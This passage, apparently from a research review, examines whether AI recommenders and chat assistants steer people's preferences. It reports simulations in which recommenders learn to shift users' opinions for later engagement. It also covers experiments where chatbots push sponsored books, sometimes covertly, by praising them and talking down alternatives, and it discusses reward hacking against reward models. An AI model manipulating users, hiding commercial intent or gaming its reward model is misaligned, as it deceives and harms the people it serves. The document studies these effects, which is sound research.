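The arithmetic doesn't show whether the change is good. Item B could instead be a dull beginner's lesson that turns someone into a happy runner, and the numbers would be the same. Carroll and colleagues note that their own example seems sinister or benign depending on the story attached to it. Brown argues that recommendations can help people question and understand who they are, so a system that left everyone's preferences untouched would not be ideal either.

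### What happened with simulated users

Three groups of researchers have tested whether software would learn to change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive to change users "present" if changing them would raise the system's score. The incentive is "revealed" if the training method would lead the system to act on it, given enough data and capacity, and "pursued" if the system does act on it. Training only on immediate results can hide an incentive that is present.

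One experiment used a game in which cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next turn. Ordinary learners trained only on the present turn almost never cooperated, as intended. The experiment then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner's own training still counted only the present turn, because the outer loop selected learners that happened to give up reward now for more later.

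The team also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service less when they had little interest in what they saw. Over 20 runs, the outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from changes it had caused, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

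Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that explicitly plans ahead. They define user tampering as changing a person's opinions through recommendations to increase their later engagement. They test for it by asking whether the system would have recommended something else if its recommendations had no effect on the person's preferences.

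The simulated system made 30 recommendations per session, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing news source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Seeing articles from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. For left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users and did not use this strategy on the centrist.

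This is an example of item B, with an early loss followed by a larger gain. But a crude method that recommended at random for ten turns and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as much reward. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward in this simulation, yet repeated training runs kept producing it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such a strategy harms users by comparing a system trained on long-term engagement with one trained only on the next response. It scored each system's recommendations by users' preferences at that moment, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

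| System | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scored best on the measure a company would normally use and worst on the other two. The penalty reversed this but reduced the long-term system's engagement by 30%. The short-term system pushed users in the same direction as the long-term one, but less far.

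All three groups wrote the rules by which their simulated people changed, and the 2022 team chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The results show that standard training methods can find manipulative strategies when they exist, but not how often they exist among real people. The systems also steered users by choosing from a few fixed options, without producing any content. The simulations therefore support the claim that a system can earn more reward by changing its users, but they don't show whether producing content would increase that reward.

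### What researchers have found since

Experiments with people show that ranking alone can change opinions, though not always. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. They also began to follow conservative activists, and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Any effect of producing content would add to the effect of ranking.

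In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), more partisan recommendations on a copy of YouTube had no detectable polarising effect on viewers' attitudes. The four experiments had nearly 9,000 participants, so a large immediate effect would probably have shown up. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average (University of Pennsylvania, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*), and the theory is about changes that build up over repeated visits.

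Even a lasting change in behaviour can have another explanation. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

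Luo and colleagues think that people already liked celebrity videos more than the recommender's data suggested. The campaign produced new data on that interest, and the recommender then showed people more of these videos. If so, the lasting change was in the recommender, and the videos may not have changed what people wanted.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate up to 20,000 shoppers through 15 rounds of recommending, choosing and retraining. Generative recommenders that output item IDs generally kept each shopper's recommendations more varied than conventional recommenders did. Because every item came from a fixed Amazon catalogue, the study didn't test generated content and suggests only that generating IDs need not narrow what people see.

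### Large catalogues leave less to add

The first objection to the argument is that big platforms have so many videos that something very close to item B probably exists already. Gamba and colleagues put the largest catalogues at hundreds of millions of items by the 2010s.

Suppose the reward from each item, for a given user, follows a bell curve. The expected score of the best of *n* items grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the average, which is very slow. More exact values are:

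| Items to choose from | Expected best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |

Going from a million candidates to a billion therefore adds only about 1.2 standard deviations. A generator that made 999 million more videos of the same general quality would use a lot of computing for little gain.

This objection is strong for entertainment feeds but much weaker for advertising. An advertiser with three films for one shoe is at the top of the table, and going from three versions to 1,000 adds 2.4 standard deviations. The same applies to any narrow combination of product, person and moment for which few items exist.

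The calculation also assumes that the generator only draws more items from the same curve, but training can move the curve. If a generator's average video scored two standard deviations above the average human one, its best of 1,000 would score 5.2, higher than the best of a million human videos. If its average were two standard deviations below the human one, even its best of a billion would score only 4.1. The shape of the curve also matters, because extra candidates help far more when a few items do vastly better than the rest, as viral videos do.

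### Human creators already follow the reward

People who make videos for a living watch their view counts and make more of what works. When YouTube rewarded clicks, creators' misleading thumbnails spread. A ranking system and the millions of creators who respond to it are already a kind of generator, with the creators producing the content.

Human creators also adapt content to their audience, but more slowly than a generative system can, and they see only totals. A creator can learn that knee-injury videos do well among runners, but not that a particular shopper is worried about their knees tonight. Making a video for one person would also rarely be profitable.

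Creators have less reason than a platform to make item B. The person who makes B gets the 0.5, while the later rewards of 1.5 go to whoever makes the videos the worried shopper watches next. A platform collects the reward from every visit, so it can accept the early loss. Creators with loyal subscribers can make up some of that loss, as can a shoe company that runs a long campaign. Creator adaptation should therefore close most of the gap for content that brings an immediate reward and less of it for content that brings a reward only by changing the viewer.

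### Searching harder can select mistakes

A generator usually trains on a reward model's predictions, and the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to produce one whose predicted score is far too high. Suppose a system always picks the video with the highest predicted score, and one generated video in 1,000 has a quirk that gives it a predicted score of 0.90 when its real value is 0.10. The reward model scores all the other videos correctly, and the best of them is worth 0.60 in a batch of 10, 0.70 in a batch of 1,000 and 0.72 in a batch of 10,000.

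| Videos tried | Chance that a flawed one wins | Average predicted score of the winner | Average real value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In one kind of reward hacking, the predicted score rises while the real value collapses. JD.com built AdaGRPO to limit this problem, which can arise in more ways when a system makes its own content. Such a system could therefore steer people less effectively than one that ranks a modest list of well-understood items.

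How much protection this gives depends on what the reward model gets wrong. The flawed videos in the example fail to get real clicks, so the company will notice and can retrain the reward model on users' new responses. But a reward model can predict clicks perfectly and still be a poor guide to what is good for the user. Better click data would correct the prediction errors, but it would also make the system more effective at producing content that gets clicks without being good for the user.

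### Short-sighted training and users who push back

A system trained only on the immediate response would choose item A, which earns a reward of 1, over item B, which earns 0.5. It has no direct incentive to accept a lower reward now to change the user. Much current training works this way, including training on Kuaishou's feedback score, which counts mostly quick responses to a single video.

However, a system optimized over a short horizon can still influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but erodes people's trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, and a chatbot trained on user approval might flatter users for the same reason. A system with a longer horizon would account for the lost trust. Lengthening the horizon therefore removes some harmful incentives but creates others.

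Horizons can also be long in practice. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes podcast recommendations that aim at lasting listening habits, which take 60 days to observe directly. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a large recommender trained on the reward from a whole session did better on estimates of long-term value than versions trained to imitate past choices, though only in offline tests. Companies can also lengthen the horizon unintentionally. If engineers train a model on clicks but keep whichever version has the best retention after a month, their choice acts much like Krueger and colleagues' outer loop.

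Users may also limit how far a system can move them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model an opinion *x* between −1 and 1. After each item a person consumes, it becomes

$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u$$

where *x*₀ is the person's original opinion, *u* is the position of the recommended content, and α and β set how strongly the original and latest opinions count. Take someone who starts at −1 and always consumes content at +1, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.3. Their opinion settles at about −0.14, a large shift but well short of full conversion. If they gradually stop consuming the content, they return to −1, and if they cut back whenever they have drifted too far, they can keep the shift within a limit they choose.

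The model assumes that opinions drift back when exposure stops and that people can tell how far they have moved. The second assumption is doubtful for changes that feel like one's own idea. In the two-item example, item B is profitable for the system even if the shopper's worry lasts for only two more visits, so it would remain profitable if the worry faded slowly.

### Culture without human creators

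The broadest version of the argument is about whole cultures. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden AI takeover. They treat ideas, habits and works of art as variants that compete to spread, some by helping people and others by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, all of these variants have needed people to create, share and preserve them, so ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear when those communities failed.

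They argue that AI could weaken this protection because it is the first technology that might replace people in every cultural role, including choosing what spreads. A system that tests huge numbers of variants could also find psychological weak points faster than A/B tests have, leaving societies less time to learn how to guard each new one.

In the milder outcome they describe, AI makes most culture but still makes it for people, and human creators work in niches or direct the AI. They don't consider this obviously bad, though people would have much less control over how culture develops. In the extreme outcome, AI systems are also the main audience, and harmful ideas no longer need human communities to survive.

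The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment to support its claims about culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This section depends more on the narrower question of whether replacing human creators, while the audience stays human, would remove a real check on steering.

The protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends mainly on the people who adopt an idea, and Kuaishou's viewers are still human when the videos are generated. Whether a person or a model made a video, the company loses money if it drives viewers away or leaves them unable to buy anything, though this is a weak safeguard against milder harms.

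Creators provide a different check, because they can refuse to make content. This protects people well where few creators supply the content, but hardly at all in a large open catalogue. Suppose 99.9% of creators would refuse to make a video that frightens people about their knees. On a platform with 10,000 creators, about ten would still be willing, and a ranking system needs only one such video. At a publisher with 20 creators, the chance that even one is willing is about 2%.

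Relying on human creators limits the quantity of content. Ten willing creators can make a few hundred frightening videos, but not a different one for each of several million worried runners. A generator removes that limit. Human creators also make many things for reasons other than reach, such as curiosity or loyalty to a craft. Viewers can compare these with content made to maximize the recommender's reward. If generated items crowded them out, viewers would lose that comparison, even if no single generated item were more persuasive than a human one.

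### Predictions that separate the two views

The two views predict different results in experiments that a large platform could run. In each test below, the ranking system and the generator optimize the same reward and serve similar users.

| Test | If production steers more strongly | If it adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the ranking system's catalogue from 100 items to 100 million | The generator keeps a clear lead over even the largest catalogue | The lead shrinks almost to nothing |
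| Let the generator try more candidates for each request | Real responses rise along with predicted ones | Predicted responses rise while real ones level off or fall |
| Add the generator's most successful items to an open catalogue and give creators time to respond | The generator stays ahead | Creators and the ranking system catch up |
| Train the generator on 60 days of reward instead of the next response | It makes more items that do badly at first and pay later, and its lead grows | It makes much the same items, and its lead stays the same |
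| Afterwards, show everyone the same fixed feed for a month | People who saw generated items still choose differently | The two groups' choices converge |

The last test needs a fixed feed to avoid the problem seen with the sleep reminders. If each group's recommender kept learning, a lasting difference between the groups could come from what the software had learned about people rather than from a change in the people. The researchers would also have to ask participants whether they were glad about what they had watched and bought, because none of these results would show whether someone had gained a new hobby or a needless fear.

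Kuaishou is well placed to run the first test because it already has one recommender that chooses from existing videos and another that can also have new ones made. It would mainly have to limit how many existing videos each group of viewers could receive.

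## Do people choose differently when the system writes the pitch?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a simple test at Princeton University of whether writing a pitch steers people more than ranking does. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a shop. In some versions of the shop, the system only put sponsored titles first, while in others it also presented arguments for them.

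### The Princeton experiments

The catalogue held 5,495 real e-books priced between $2.99 and $10, taken from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software picked a fifth of the books shown to each person at random and marked them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better a match, on average, than the other books, and someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

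Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search placement was an ordinary results page with ten books, two of them sponsored and at the top. Nothing marked them as sponsored.
- Chat placement was an assistant that found five books and showed them in a row, with the sponsored one first. Each book had its usual catalogue description.
- Chat persuasion used the same assistant and display, but the model wrote the descriptions and had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly.
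- Labelled persuasion added a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products.
- Concealed persuasion told the model to push the sponsored book without letting the reader notice.

In the four chat versions, each person talked to one of five leading models of the time, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2). The last two columns of the table show how many people kept their book when the team offered them a dollar instead, before and after they learned which books it had promoted.

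| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book, before | Kept the book, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

With chat persuasion, the rate ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had only about 80 people per version, and no difference between models was significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

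### Same books, different words

The most informative comparison is between chat placement and chat persuasion, which differ only in the written promotion. Both use the same catalogue, search tool and display, and put the sponsored book in the same place. The promotion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points (95% interval 25.4 to 43.3). If it discouraged nobody from choosing a sponsored book, it persuaded nearly half of those who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one. Moving from the search page to the chat without a pitch added 4.4 points, which could be due to chance.

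No group read neutral descriptions written by a model, so part of the gain could in principle come from new descriptions of any kind. This probably explains little of the gain, because neutral rewriting would have improved all five descriptions and given readers no particular reason to prefer the sponsored book.

The 34 points measure what a pitch adds once the list of products is fixed. The experiment does not show that writing is generally a stronger tool than ranking, because a ranking system decides which products appear, and the team held that constant by making one book in five sponsored. If a shop filled four of the five places with sponsored books, people picking at random would choose a sponsored book 80% of the time, without any persuasion.

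The team also left out one combination of page and text:

| | Catalogue descriptions | Persuasive descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | Not tested |
| Chat | 26.8% | 61.2% |

If persuasive descriptions on an ordinary search page also brought the rate to about 60%, a shop could get the whole effect by rewriting its product pages. A much lower rate would mean the conversation matters too, perhaps because people trust an assistant that has just answered their question.

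### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues had three other AI models label the techniques in each book description, and counted a technique only when all three agreed. They then compared how often each technique appeared for sponsored and unsponsored books in the same conversation.

In the chat persuasion version, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Links to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common, and claims about a book's reception that nobody could check against the catalogue were 43 points more common. Outright false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points. Sponsored books also got 67 more words on average.

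The models also made the unsponsored books sound less appealing. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books than for sponsored ones, and flat descriptions that read like a genre label were 42 points more common. For example, a reader who asks for fiction about the Second World War might get a warm paragraph about the sponsored novel and a single line saying that an unsponsored one is slow in places.

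Making the alternatives sound less appealing was more closely linked to people's choices than praising the sponsored book was. With other techniques held constant, a conversation in which the model hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one was an estimated 20.9 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one in which it hedged about both equally. The estimate was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of unsponsored books and 11.8 for linking sponsored ones to the reader's tastes. Almost every conversation used superlatives for the sponsored book, so the data cannot show how much they mattered.

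These are correlations, because the models chose their techniques as each conversation developed. A reader who describes their tastes at length gives the model more information and may also be easier to please. Still, unlike most advertisements in a feed, an assistant also describes competing products.

### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked the books they thought the system had favoured. A person's detection score is the share of those picks that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero, and the table gives the average for everyone in the group.

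The 17.9% for chat persuasion therefore combines two results. Only 22.3% of the group noticed any bias, but when those people picked the books they thought the assistant was pushing, they were right 80.1% of the time on average. On the search page, 11.7% reported bias, and their picks were barely better than guesses.

When the model concealed its aim, 14.6% of people noticed bias, a rate statistically indistinguishable from those in the two placement versions. Concealment also weakened the pitch, because the models praised the sponsored books less lavishly and described the other books more fairly. Even so, the sponsored share was 13.8 points higher than with chat placement. A company that used concealment to avoid notice would still keep much of the effect.

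The label and warning raised the share who noticed bias to 39.9%, but more than half of the group still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 points lower than without the label, with an interval from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so a modest benefit from labelling is quite possible. This comparison is also less reliable than the others, because the team tested the labelled and concealed versions in February, about two weeks after the rest, on newly recruited people.

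The detection score for the labelled version probably understates what people saw. Participants were asked about "bias", and those who saw a "Sponsored" label may not have counted open promotion as bias.

Other experiments on warnings have had mixed results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flatters its users. A label that only identified it as AI did not measurably change how people saw it. Explicit warnings about flattery lowered moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence in conversations about public policy.

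The subject may explain the difference, since people often have views on policy before they start talking and may have none about five unfamiliar novels. The content of the warning could also matter, since readers of the Princeton warning learned that the chatbot would promote some products, but not that it would talk down the others.

### The book or a dollar

The dollar offer was meant to test whether people valued what they had chosen. Before participants learned about the promotion, the groups did not differ significantly in how many kept their books. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the pitch created real conviction.

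The data don't fully support that reading. The figures cover everyone in a group, including people who chose an unsponsored book, so they don't show how much the steered readers valued theirs. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60% of every group preferred the dollar. Many participants apparently cared little about which book they got, and that would make them easier to steer.

After the team explained the promotion and offered the same choice again, most people who had kept their book still chose it. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion version, by 3.2 points with chat placement, and by 1.2 points on the search page, though the last drop could be due to chance. In the chat persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and five switched from the dollar to the book.

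Being steered did these readers little harm, because the sponsored books were popular titles that the search tool had matched to their requests. In the exit survey, people in the persuasion versions were about as confident as everyone else that their book suited them. A shopper steered to a $170 pair of shoes instead of a $90 pair would lose more.

### From instructions to ordinary assistants

The Princeton models were instructed to persuade, and participants had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, as real shoppers can. Both conditions make the pitch more likely to work. Each person also chose only once, so the experiment measured how the pitch steered a single decision and could not detect a preference shift. With repeated use, people might come to trust the assistant or grow suspicious of it.

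Models need less pressure than this to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study, *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative after the operator's instructions gently nudged them towards it. In the newer study's tests, a short user request for a table cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table gives every option the same space, which would make it harder for a model to give a rival a flat description. These tests covered only what models write and did not include people making choices.

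Live assistants also differ in how often they state a preference when recommending products. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT did so in 79% of answers, Gemini in 7% and Google's AI Overviews in 2%. A stated preference isn't evidence of commercial influence, and OpenAI says that advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's answers. But an assistant that already states preferences could start selling products with little change in style.

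### Other experiments with shoppers

An earlier experiment found a smaller effect, and participants were much more aware of being steered. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, gave people a hypothetical choice between two products. A GPT-4 assistant, which had been told not to lie, asked about their preferences and subtly steered them towards one product. About 36% of people would have switched if the assistant had favoured the other.

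That figure is the gap between steering in opposite directions, while the Princeton figure is the gap between a pitch and no pitch. If steering works equally well both ways, a 36-point gap means a shift of about 18 points in each direction, roughly half the Princeton effect.

Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants noticed the steering. An assistant's favourite is easier to spot among two products than among five. The steering worked better on people who missed it, but it also had a significant effect on those who noticed. Noticing the steering is therefore weak protection on its own, which fits the Princeton result with labels.

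In a laboratory experiment, Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group searched as usual, while the others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards pricier items. People with an AI assistant spent more, and those with the steering version spent over €1 more on average than the search group. The items they bought had similar customer ratings to everyone else's.

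The two ordinary assistants had no instructions to raise spending. Zac and Gal attribute part of the increase to the products shown, because the assistants favoured established brands while Amazon's search favoured bestsellers. Some of the effect therefore comes from product selection, which recommenders have always influenced, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the wording. Customer ratings are also a rough measure of quality, since buyers may expect less of a cheap T-shirt and rate it more leniently. Although people spent more with the assistants, they reported lower trust in them and found the task harder.

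Chatbots can also put advertisements in answers that have nothing to do with shopping. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred people's interests from the conversation and worked products into its replies. The 179 participants used it for everyday tasks and did not know that the study was about advertising, as the team explains in AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026). One group saw no ads, one saw unlabelled ads and one saw ads with a disclosure.

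Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no ads. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but with the disclosure, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Tang and colleagues measured these impressions, not purchases, so the study shows that ads can blend into an answer but doesn't show whether they increase sales.

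### Sales in real shops

The largest field experiments found much smaller effects for written copy. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised tests at a large international online retailer in 2023 and 2024, covering up to tens of millions of users or products. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by about 2–3%. AI-written marketing messages and titles for Google ads had little or no measurable effect. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3%, but the comparison group had no live help, so much of the gain may come from having any live help.

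The product descriptions come closest to the combination missing from the Princeton experiments, because people read them on ordinary pages. However, a rise in a shop's total sales measures something different from a change in which of five books someone picks. Older models also wrote the retailer's descriptions, and the aim wasn't to make one product look better than its neighbours. Still, the result suggests that better copy alone has a modest effect.

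Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse in these tests. If the AI's pitches had mainly led people to buy things they didn't want, returns would probably have risen. One member of the research team worked for the retailer during the project, and two others consulted for it.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested the sales agent Javo, a model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different versions of the sites. Revenue per visitor, including visitors who never opened the chat, was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

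The trial also compared Javo with GPT-5.2, using the same chat window, greeting, product data and instructions. Among visitors who sent at least one message, purchases and other conversions, such as bookings and sales enquiries, were 21.6% higher with Javo. Because the greeting was the same, the visitors who replied to each model should have been similar. As in the Princeton comparison, the interface stayed the same and the difference came from what the model wrote.

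Javo's maker ran the trial and has an interest in the result. Neither agent's job was to promote sponsored products over others, so the extra sales could come from clearer answers, stronger persuasion or both. Returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits the company set in advance. On 20 sites with human sales staff, Javo converted 11.26% of the visitors who chatted, about the same as the staff's 11.20%, at 1.8% of the cost per conversation.

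Advertising that stays outside the answer may work less well. Some advertisers reported a click-through rate of about 0.91% for their ads in ChatGPT, compared with an average of 6.4% on Google Search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust in AI search could drop with ads, survey shows*. These are early reports, and people who type a product into Google are often closer to buying than people in a chat.

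Recommendations from ordinary assistants do seem to lead some people to look for the product. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their later browsing. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before an assistant recommended it, 7.2% searched for the brand on Google in the following week, compared with 2.9% in similar periods before the conversation. The share who visited the brand's pages at online retailers rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. When an assistant only mentioned a brand in passing, the share who searched for it rose by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 after a recommendation.

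Someone who asks for a running watch is already likely to search for one, which would inflate these figures. But searches for competing brands that the same answers left out rose by only 0.6 points, so general interest in watches cannot explain most of the increase. The study had no random assignment and did not observe purchases, and its authors work for a company that measures how assistants affect brands.

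## How much do personal tailoring and training on people's reactions add?

The assistants in the Princeton experiments tailored each pitch to a reader's request, but the team had not trained them on which pitches sold books. Kuaishou's advertising system tailors videos to predicted interests and also trains on clicks and purchases, so it is unclear from its revenue gain which of the two mattered. The same is true of *MAPS*, another Kuaishou system, which raised revenue per user by 9.85% over a generative baseline in one part of the company's advertising.

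A shop can tailor its advertisements without training on people's reactions, for example by showing the shopper with sore knees an advertisement about cushioning that someone wrote and never tested. It can also train on reactions without tailoring, and show every visitor the same sentence, chosen because it drew more clicks than thousands of alternatives. This second method needs no information about the individual shopper, so limits on personal data would weaken tailoring but leave much of the training intact.

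### Debates with and without personal data

Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who worked on the Princeton experiments, had earlier tested tailoring in debates. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), they and their colleagues had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued in writing for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the 600 debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after debating.

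GPT-4 with personal data was the most persuasive. Compared with human opponents who had no data, it raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be due to chance. Having the data did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

The original paper also reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data, but this came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the difference in odds at 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment is therefore compatible with both no benefit from tailoring and a very large one. The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 when it had personal data with people who had none, so it reflects both tailoring and GPT-4's general skill at arguing.

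### Personal data in a much larger experiment

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale.

The team tested three ways of tailoring conversations. They put the person's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, into the model's instructions; they trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts; and they used a reward model with the same information to choose among possible replies. Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than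 one point in any study. That is small compared with the 9.4 points by which the average persuasive conversation moved opinions.

The result measures what a profile adds to a chatbot that can already read a person's objections and answer them without one. Conversations with two of the models moved opinions 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from the model adjusting to the person's replies, though a conversation also has room for more arguments.

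A small average gain can also come from a strong effect on a few people. If personal data added 20 points for 2% of participants and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what the team found. A slight gain for everybody could produce the same average.

### Why studies of tailoring disagree

Pooling earlier studies does not settle how much personalisation adds. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between language models and human persuaders. It reported that only one study had explicitly used personalisation.

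Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) warns against treating a message's perceived persuasiveness as a change in attitude. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and expressed personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they gave to charity.

The benefit of tailoring also depends on how well the message matches the recipient. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. The paper suggests that writers and recipients were better matched in the successful study. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A recommender has to infer people's interests, and its errors can cancel the gains from accurate tailoring.

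Tailoring may also matter more when there is little room to argue. In the debate experiment, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to select a few arguments. The larger political experiment had no such limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than even champion debaters, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the team limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

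One explanation the team offers is that hearing more claims may make each person more likely to meet an argument that suits them. If so, a long conversation needs little personal data because it can include many arguments. A short advertisement has room for only one or two claims, so choosing the right one for the viewer should help more.

In JD.com's test of advertising pictures, training for the highest overall click rate produced about three-fifths of the gain in clicks, and training separately on groups of shoppers added the rest. This split is approximate because the two trained versions used different methods.

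Tailoring could also become stronger as a system learns more about someone. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long survey, and a third had no personal information. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and responded to advice. The team designed the study to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones, and none of the chatbots tried to sell anything.

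### Meta's advertisements trained on clicks

The clearest field experiment on training on people's reactions comes from Meta, which offers advertisers a tool for rewriting their text. A shoe shop might enter "New running shoes in stock", look through the tool's alternatives and run up to five versions. The tool's first model learned by imitating selected examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a new model, AdLlama, trained to write text that gets more clicks.

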